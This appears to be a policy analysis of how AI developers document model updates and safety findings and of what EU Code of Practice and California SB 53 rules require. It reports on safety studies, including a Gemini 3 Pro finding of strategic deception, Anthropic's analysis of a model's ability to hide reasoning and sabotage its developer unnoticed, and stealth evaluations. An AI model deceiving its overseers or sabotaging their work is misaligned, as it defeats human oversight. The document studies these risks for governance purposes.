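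The rating for automated research drew the closest outside scrutiny. Anthropic's February report covered this threat in about five pages. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic said Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged and that AI made its research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of this work.

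METR then examined the August version with access to a private copy and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed low catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, which it treats as an early warning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

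This was more scrutiny than the policy required. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past that threshold and has redactions that would stop outside researchers from judging its conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. But METR's review came out almost four months after the coverage date, by which time Anthropic had released newer models.

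### Where the analysis appeared between reports

The table shows the main documents of 2026 and some of the releases around them.

| Date | Release or document |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of the policy, with the first Risk Report the same month |
| 7 April | Separate alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview |
| 26 May | Version 3.3, with the revised rule on off-cycle updates |
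| June | System card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 8 July | Version 3.4, with coverage dates |
| 14 August | Second Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, with a system card |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Stock market filing on automated research |

Anthropic wrote a separate document for Mythos Preview, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The original edition, dated 7 April, is specific to that model. It describes how Anthropic monitored the training, whether flaws in the process could have taught the model bad habits or spoiled the tests, and how the company uses the model. Separate sections cover how well Mythos Preview can reason without showing its thoughts, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively, all of which would help a model sabotage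 its developer's work unnoticed. The bridging rules seem designed to produce this sort of analysis. The document covers alignment, so readers interested in biological weapons need another one.

Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it, and the amended edition of 10 April opens with a change log. In one entry, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system. Anyone who read only the first edition might have thought that the whole system had withstood an attack. Both editions are online.

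The record for Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to follow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents dated a day apart. In the system card of 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing the next day for its stock market listing, it said the company had met the threshold, a decision "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

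Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The policy itself had moved in this direction. Under version 3.0, the threshold depended on whether one model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
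- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase.

The second test is demanding because doubling researchers' output might not be enough to meet it. If computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. Anthropic also specified in version 3.4 that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

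A test based on the company's expected pace does not fit easily into a system card. The card for Mythos 5.2 covers a specific question about one model, and anyone who read only that card would have missed the more important conclusion. The filing does not clearly trigger an off-cycle update, because Anthropic based its decision on models it did not yet have. It is also unclear whether any existing model now counts as past the threshold for external review.

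Some updates to the analysis appeared in system cards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that Anthropic estimated its research had sped up by at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. Including recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times. These figures describe Anthropic as a whole, and few people would look for them in the card for a model from its smallest and cheapest line. The August Risk Report would be a better place to track the estimate over time, but Anthropic does not revise it between editions.

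On 5 November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that in the coming weeks the company would share its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Such a report could connect the system cards, the filing and METR's findings, but it would also give readers another document to check.

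### Mowshowitz's assessment

Zvi Mowshowitz was at first unimpressed by version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in his newsletter, thezvi, soon after the policy came out, he called it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Because Anthropic could change the contents at any time, he thought the whole arrangement depended on trust. He saw the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which senior people could veto a decision as the soft commitments that seemed to matter most.

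The revision of May 2026 supports his point about flexibility. Within about three months, Anthropic had changed the rule meant to keep its Risk Reports current. It did so openly and followed its stated procedure, which requires board approval and a public record of the differences. Under that procedure, outsiders can see a rule change but not prevent it.

Mowshowitz had also doubted the value of periodic Risk Reports, but the August edition changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in his newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He praised the report on the assumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

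His concern about timing was the gap between the coverage date and publication. He wrote that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The bridging rules only partly address this concern. If Anthropic released a significantly more capable model during that month, the off-cycle rule would require an analysis of it. The rule would not cover a weakened safeguard, a new tool, or an internal model whose risks Anthropic judged to be only slightly greater.

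On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. With fewer public releases, the rule on internal models matters more. That rule allows 30 days for an analysis, starting only when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks. A new model could therefore be helping to build its successor for more than two weeks before the public learns what risks Anthropic sees in it.

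## Google's Gemini model cards and separate safety reports

Unlike Anthropic, which divides its documentation by date, Google divides it by subject. For a major Gemini model, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes a short model card, a longer safety report on severe risks, and a web page on how it ran the capability benchmarks. A smaller update may get a new card but no new safety report, in which case readers have to rely on the report for an earlier model.

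### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the preview label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without any safety documentation. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw the missing model card as a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google had told Fortune on 2 April that the documents were "forthcoming".

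| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 April | Google replies that documents are forthcoming |
| Later in April | First model card |
| 9 May | Updated card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview |
| 27 June | Latest update to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card |
| By 1 August | Technical report on the 2.5 series |

The dispute continued after Google published the first card. Fortune later reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, had called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A Google spokesperson said that a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". Bankston feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

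Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the next technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The public could therefore use a model for months before seeing the details, as long as Google called it a preview. Waiting is reasonable in that a developer expects to change a preview model and may have to repeat its tests, but the label describes the developer's plans and doesn't change the risks to people using the model in the meantime. Google could have published the results it had, with a version and date, and revised them later.

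Google's next major release showed that it was practical to publish a model card and a safety report while a model was still in preview. Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" in November 2025, as Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, and published both documents that month. OpenAI also documented GPT-5.6 while it was still a preview.

### The documents for Gemini 3 Pro

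| Document | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 8 pages | Architecture, training data, hardware, where the model is available, benchmark results, intended uses, known limitations, content-safety tests, summary of severe risks |
| Frontier Safety Framework report | 25 pages | Threat models, test methods and results, outside testing, safeguards, security, and whether the model notices that it is being tested |
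| Evaluation methods page | Web page | Further benchmarks and how Google ran them |

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach one of these levels before the next assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that the model reached no critical level but passed the alert threshold for hacking.

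The card's content-safety scores show only how the model differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The text-safety result, for example, fell by 10.4%, apparently an improvement, but Google gives neither model's actual rate. Google also warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it has improved the tests. Readers therefore can't add up the changes from several cards to compare a new model with a much older one.

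Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has the same summary table as the model card but adds context that changes how some entries read. Both documents state that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. Only the report explains that Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, that the new model had extra tools, including web search, and that it found unintended shortcuts in two challenges. Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those two without the shortcuts.

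Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it did significantly better on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google revised its framework between the two models and says in the report that the new one is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be right, but anyone who compared only the ratings could conclude that the newer model contained less knowledge about weapons.

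The card also leaves out an important finding from outside testers, who saw a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could occasionally affect users but thought severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness (the ability to work out and use details of its own setting).

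### Results from an earlier version

Google used different versions of Gemini 3 Pro for different parts of the safety report:

| Evidence | Version |
|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | Final |
| AI research tasks | Final |
| Manipulation study with 610 participants | Final, among others |
| Full set of CBRN tests | "Similar earlier version", with limited extra tests on the final one |
| Stealth and situational awareness | "Similar earlier version" |
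| Outside testing | "Similar earlier version" |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Google DeepMind justified this by saying that its capability tests showed no "material capability change" in the final version. It published no scores comparing the two versions and did not name either snapshot. OpenAI had named both snapshots in its o3-mini card ten months earlier.

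The card lists 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges as key results for Gemini 3 Pro, without mentioning that Google had tested a different snapshot.

The missing detail matters for the finding on deception. Both the deceptive behaviour and the evidence that the model lacked the skill to do serious harm came from an earlier version. Google's capability tests support assuming that the later version also lacks that skill. They are weaker support for assuming that its deceptive behaviour is unchanged, because more training can change behaviour that such tests don't measure, as happened with GPT-4o's April update.

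### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, published on 19 February 2026, refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Gemini 3.1 Pro is based, in ten of its fields, including architecture, training data, known limitations and safeguards. This works well for hardware but is less convenient for known limitations, because readers have to open the older card to find the model's knowledge cutoff date.

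The card also gives Google's general argument for carrying results forward to later models, which it calls a "safety buffer". If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google writes, "we can assume models developed before the next regular testing interval will not reach" the corresponding critical level. Google tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability.

This is a clearer principle than OpenAI's "largely the same", but it depends on how fast models improve and how long the interval is, which the card does not specify. The card reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model was inconsistent on the others and stayed below the alert threshold, so the buffer was sufficient, but a large improvement had occurred within three months.

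For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ran a full evaluation, mostly in Deep Think mode, and did not use the buffer to skip tests this time. It put the results in a table in the model card and published no separate safety report. For more details on "our evaluations and the mitigations we deploy", it linked to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That report can explain how Google runs its tests, but it came out three months earlier and has no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

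The table gives figures for AI research but not for hacking. On AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 relative to a human solution, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. For hacking, Google says only that the model's ability had increased without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed the alert threshold for hacking, so the buffer did not apply and readers most needed numbers here. Google had published hacking results for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved none of the 13 challenges in a newer and harder set.

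Bankston's fear therefore only partly came true. Google still published separate results for a model derived from another, but it covered severe risks in three pages, whereas the original model had a full report. Google also reused some text without checking it. A footnote about the tone of the model's refusals still names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison, while the table above it uses Gemini 3 Pro.

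### The Flash updates of 2026

The Flash models show why Google might want to share one safety report among several releases. Google DeepMind's web page *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May 2026), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September). The last three appeared within about six weeks, and writing a 25-page report for each would have taken a lot of work, much of it repetitive. In July, Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report on its frontier safety page.

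Sharing works less well when safeguards change. Google says under known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". It does not explain there what it strengthened or why, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the safeguards as of November 2025, so readers could not learn from it what had changed.

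The same passage shows why a short fact is sometimes worth restating. Gemini 3.7 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, but in some areas its knowledge may stop at January 2025, as with earlier Gemini 3 models. Readers would have missed this difference if the card had only linked to an older one.

### A new report for Gemini 4 Argon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Google's next leading model on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google had already dropped its plan for a Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon* that Google first gave Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme and planned to widen access as it improved the safeguards.

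The card is dated 13 October, the same day as a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The partners therefore seem to have had the model for up to two weeks before the public could read about its risks, although Google lists only the latest date for each card, so there may have been an earlier edition. Restricting access to a model justifies a short delay better than calling it a preview does, because it reduces the number of people exposed.

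This time Google DeepMind wrote a new report under a new name, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for the card, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on thezvi. Google's stated reason, quoted in the post, was that capabilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks required "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

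The test results were another reason not to judge Argon by the older report, which put Gemini 3 Pro below the alert threshold for biology. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for hacking and for biological weapons, or that the model was approaching a threshold for stealth and situational awareness.

Google also had to rely more on the safeguards. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google described them in about two pages and gave no scores for how well they worked. The Argon report has separate sections on which harmful requests the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, for both hacking and CBRN risks.

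Besides Argon, the report covers two broader topics. Google assessed how far AI had automated research inside Google DeepMind and how its models might escape human control. These findings depend on how the whole company works, and they may change before Google releases another major model. Anthropic puts similar assessments in its scheduled Risk Reports.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but found it frustrating to use, writing in his thezvi post that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accused Google of switching the comparison model between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash so that Argon always won, most clearly in the sycophancy results. Either choice can be reasonable, since one was the last Pro release and the other the most recent Flash, but showing both throughout would have answered the objection.

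### Sharing a report between models

Separating the model card from the safety report helps readers with different needs. A software developer can find Gemini 3 Pro's input limit on the first page of its card without reading about weapons tests, and a specialist gets far more detail from the safety report than a short card could hold. Google can also reuse the threat models and test methods for later Gemini models, since these change less often than the results.

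Google's Gemini 3 Pro report mixes general explanations of a threat with results for one model, so anyone using it for Gemini 3.1 Pro must decide which paragraphs still apply. A separate document on threats and methods, with a short results report for each model, would make this easier.

Dividing information between the model card and the safety report can also make a safety argument harder to follow. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (2026), a comparison that includes both Gemini 3 Pro documents, proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. For deception in Gemini 3 Pro, the card gives the conclusion that the model is below the critical level, and the report gives the behaviour and the reasoning. Readers can't trace the evidence further because the two snapshots and the outside testers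 are unnamed. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, objected that readers had no way to confirm who the testers were. If Google named the testers, they could at least confirm the basic facts.

Google already keeps better records of changes to its safety framework than of changes to its model cards. On its frontier safety page, Google DeepMind lists all four versions of the framework with their dates, including *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which it used for Gemini 3 Pro, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Its list of model cards has one link and one date for each entry. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, three months after the release, and does not mention the April card that Bankston had criticised.

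## What EU, Californian and OECD rules require when a model changes

Until August 2025, frontier developers could largely decide whether an update needed a document. The EU and then California have since made some documents compulsory. Under EU rules, developers write detailed reports that mostly go to regulators, while California requires a shorter, public report. A third scheme, which the OECD runs for the G7 countries, is voluntary and covers a developer's practices as a whole.

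### The EU's three documents

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. "Providers", the companies that develop these models and put them on the market, must keep technical documentation up to date throughout a model's life, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

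Providers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties with fines. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

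Signatories write three main documents:

| Document | What it covers | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | How the company assesses and limits systemic risk across its models | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models |
| Model Report | One model's risks, tests and safeguards | The AI Office |
| Model Documentation Form | Basic facts about one model, such as its size, training data and intended uses | Companies that build on the model, and authorities on request |

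The Framework and the Model Report come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. The Framework is a standing document that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, and when the company expects its models to pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must assess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it.

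The Model Report is a release document, and it must contain much of the information missing from the system cards of 2025 and 2026. The company must describe every version of the model on the market and how the versions differ in their risks and safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the report would have to cover the July and August versions together. The company must also supply the system prompt, all test results relevant to systemic risk, and at least five random samples of the model's input and output from each relevant test. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

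That last requirement is especially useful for a model that will change, because the company has to decide in advance what would make its conclusion out of date. The company must also outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office does not approve these plans in advance, whereas medical device regulators can approve some changes in advance.

Signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details, so the public may see little of these documents.

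The third document, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk, though some open-source models are exempt. It consists mostly of short answers, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for its training process. It has no fields for safety test results.

### When a Model Report needs an update

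A company must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in the report has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
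- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or test methods have materially improved.

Because new tools and uses count as changes, a product like OpenAI's continuously running "dots" agents could require a documentation update even though the Astra model behind it is unchanged.

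If a company deliberately changes a model and releases the result, it must complete the new risk assessment and the updated report before the release. OpenAI published its addendum on sensitive conversations 24 days after the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, which would have been too late if the addendum had been a Model Report on a material change. When something else prompts the new assessment and report, such as an incident, the company only has to finish them "within a reasonable amount of time".

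The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of internal approval. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, as long as it promptly sends an interim version explaining why it went ahead. A company can therefore release an update before the Office has read about it.

The company decides whether a change is material, which is a weakness. GPT-4o's April 2025 update predates the Code but makes a good test case. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. The update's sycophancy does not fit any of them well, because the Code defines manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must also consider other possible risks, including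 risks to public mental health, so a careful company might have included sycophancy. But OpenAI had no test for it and had favourable user data, so before launch it would probably have seen no reason to update its report. The duty to do so might have arisen only when users complained, and by then OpenAI was already withdrawing the update.

A periodic deadline provides a second check. For a model that is among a company's most capable on the market, the AI Office must receive an updated report at least every six months. The company can skip it in three situations:

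- The model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another for every risk the company has identified.

The deadline limits how long the AI Office can remain unaware of a change that the company wrongly dismissed as minor. It does not help with a company's less capable models, even if far more people use them.

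Companies must also run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, suggests trigger points during development, including each doubling of effective compute, the end of each phase of later training, and the moment before the model gets new tools. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute, but for a much larger assessment. METR does not claim that its template is enough to make the risks acceptable.

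### One model with many versions

A new model needs its own report before launch, while a changed version of an existing model needs an updated report only if the change is material. The Commission defined the boundary between the two in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

A model first learns from a huge collection of text and other data in a large pre-training run. In a passage that METR quotes in its template, the Commission counts everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model, before or after release. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that a provider's own later work, including fine-tuning for a special purpose, never creates a new model.

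Product names therefore do not affect whether a release counts as a new model under EU law. Google describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the two may well be one model under that law, although each has its own model card. Developers rarely disclose which releases share a pre-training run, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a release needed a new report or only an update.

A different rule applies to other companies, which become providers themselves if they modify the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into its original training. For example, if a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another company trains it further with 1.2 × 10²⁵, or 40% of the original amount, that company becomes the provider of a new model. The same further training by the original developer would not create a new model.

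The original developer already has duties that cover the model's whole life, but without the threshold, a company that had heavily retrained someone else's model would have none. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a modifier that passes the threshold needs to document only its changes and the new training data. This is in effect a legal form of addendum, so readers also need the original developer's documentation.

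The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Until the Court rules, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* has rules for carry-forward. A company can do less work on a model if it shows that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time. To do so, it must establish that:

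- it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise;
- the model scores no higher on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases;
- it knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The company then doesn't need independent outside testers for that risk, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If the comparison holds for every risk, the company can also skip the six-month update. It must still justify the comparison in its Model Report.

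*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's three sizes of model. If Anthropic shows that its largest model, Opus, is safe, and it gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for the two smaller models.

These conditions require more than the reasons developers gave in their cards. To reuse earlier results for Gemini 3 Pro or the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the Code, Google and OpenAI would have had to run suitable benchmarks and consider whether the model's tendencies had changed.

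Under the Code, a reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment. If model B gets reduced treatment because it resembles model A, the Code does not specify whether B can serve as the reference for model C. If it can, small increases in risk could accumulate from one release to the next. A model can also serve as a reference if it was on the market before 10 July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The AI Office may never have received a report on such a model.

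If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a new danger in it, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made no such promise in the cards where they reused earlier results.

### Change logs and old versions

The Code requires each update to a Framework or Model Report to have a version number, a date and a change log describing "how and why" the company changed it. Anthropic's vague entry on its off-cycle updates would probably not meet this requirement. But the Code does not explicitly require the log to give old figures, which OpenAI left out when it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores.

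The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires companies to update their Model Documentation when relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model. They must keep previous editions until 10 years after the model went on the market. The chapter sets no deadline for updates.

Companies that build on a model receive the latest documentation intended for them. They can request more information if they need it to understand the model's abilities and limits, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. They have no stated right to earlier editions, so a regulator could find out what the developer wrote two years ago, but a company that didn't save a copy might not be able to.

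The form makes it easier to tell which versions of a model a document covers, because the company must list the publicly available versions alongside the model's name.

The form also has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity. The suggested evidence is a secure hash (a code that changes if anyone alters the files) for a downloadable model, and the web address for an online service. As with chat-latest, an address that stays the same when the model changes is poor evidence of which version is running. The field is meant only for authorities, so companies that build on the model do not receive it, although they have the most practical need to know when the model has changed.

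### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It requires two main public documents.

One is a standing framework, which developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish, follow and review at least once a year. If they make a material change to it, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The framework covers catastrophic risk. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, summarises this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

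The other is a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. All frontier developers must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside testers were involved. The report is due before or at release. A system card or model card that contains this information counts.

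SB 53, as signed on 29 September 2025, does not define "substantially modified", although it defines related terms such as "frontier model", "deploy" and "catastrophic risk". AB 2013, an earlier California law on documenting training data, defines a substantial modification as an update to an AI system that "materially changes its functionality or performance", and expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Courts could use that definition when they interpret SB 53, but SB 53 contains no instruction to do so.

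The choice of definition would change the outcome for many updates. Under AB 2013's wording, OpenAI would have had a hard time arguing that GPT-4o's April 2025 update was not substantial, because the company was trying to improve the model's personality and problem-solving. If the phrase instead means a change that affects catastrophic risk, the same update would probably have needed no report. (OpenAI made it before SB 53 existed, so the question is hypothetical.)

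It is also unclear whether giving a model new tools counts as modifying it under SB 53. The law refers to a modified version of a model and defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer could argue that adding a browser to an existing model does not modify it. The EU's Code lists access to new tools among its examples of model changes.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with a release but does not require them to revise it later. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A report that was accurate at launch but is now out of date would not obviously break this rule.

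Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed risk assessments of internal use from the public documents. Developers now send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The public would therefore learn nothing from this law about an internal system like Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in a Risk Report.

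METR revised its template on 18 November 2025 to take account of SB 53, which Newsom had signed seven weeks earlier. The new edition adds sections on risk reports for internal use and on keeping a change log. It also marks which passages come from the EU Code and which from SB 53, so a developer whose legal duties change can see what to revise.

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has since built on it with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ most clearly in oversight after release. New York sets up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, so its regulator should learn of a problem with an update sooner.

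### An invented update under both sets of rules

Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue released its most capable model, Heron, in the EU and California on Monday 1 February 2027, and the AI Office received the Model Report that day. The company plans to release a refresh under the same name on Monday 7 June. It has trained Heron further to work longer without help and added a tool that controls a web browser.

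Under EU rules, the refresh still counts as the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. The Code lists both further training and new tools among its examples, so the company has to consider whether they undermine its earlier case for accepting the risks. A browser could let Heron carry out attacks that it could previously only describe, and longer independent work could make it harder to supervise. The company would struggle to dismiss both changes without testing them together.

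The Code lets a company reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so it might keep the old report's account of how novices could misuse biological knowledge. But it would need new hacking tests with the browser switched on, because the Code requires companies to test a model with tools equivalent to those it will have in use.

California requires a transparency report if the refreshed Heron is "substantially modified", which the further training makes likely on most readings. If the company had added only the browser, it could reasonably have argued that no report was due.

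| Document | When it is due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report, if the change is material | Complete before 7 June. If the company approves it on 4 June, it must send it by 11 June, or by 2 July with the full good-faith extension | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
| EU Model Report, if the change is not material | 1 August, six months after the first report | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
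| EU Model Documentation | No fixed deadline | Companies that build on Heron, and authorities on request |
| EU Framework | Only if the refresh shows that it is inadequate, otherwise at the next yearly assessment | AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
| California transparency report, if Heron is substantially modified | 7 June | Everyone |
| California framework | Within 30 days of a material change to the framework itself | Everyone |
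| California summary of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |

The date of 2 July assumes that the 15-day extension starts when the ordinary five days end. The company could avoid the August report by releasing a more capable model within the following month, but not by claiming that Heron is unchanged, because the company has changed both the model's abilities and its tools.

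Under the EU rules, the AI Office would receive the detailed tests of the refresh and the reasoning behind the decision to release it. A Heron user in Paris might have to rely on the report that the company published for California, which could be little more than a summary. If the company judged the change minor under both sets of rules, it would not have to publish a new safety document on 7 June, and the AI Office would hear about the refresh in August.

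### Training-data summaries for a family of models

EU providers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. Outsiders can therefore check whether these summaries cover every model in a family.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on 4 August 2026, two days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), the lab's evaluation from that date, reports that it found a summary for Luna through one of OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI had last updated the summary on 23 July, two weeks after the model's general release. The lab found no equivalent for Sol or Terra, although OpenAI had released all three models together.

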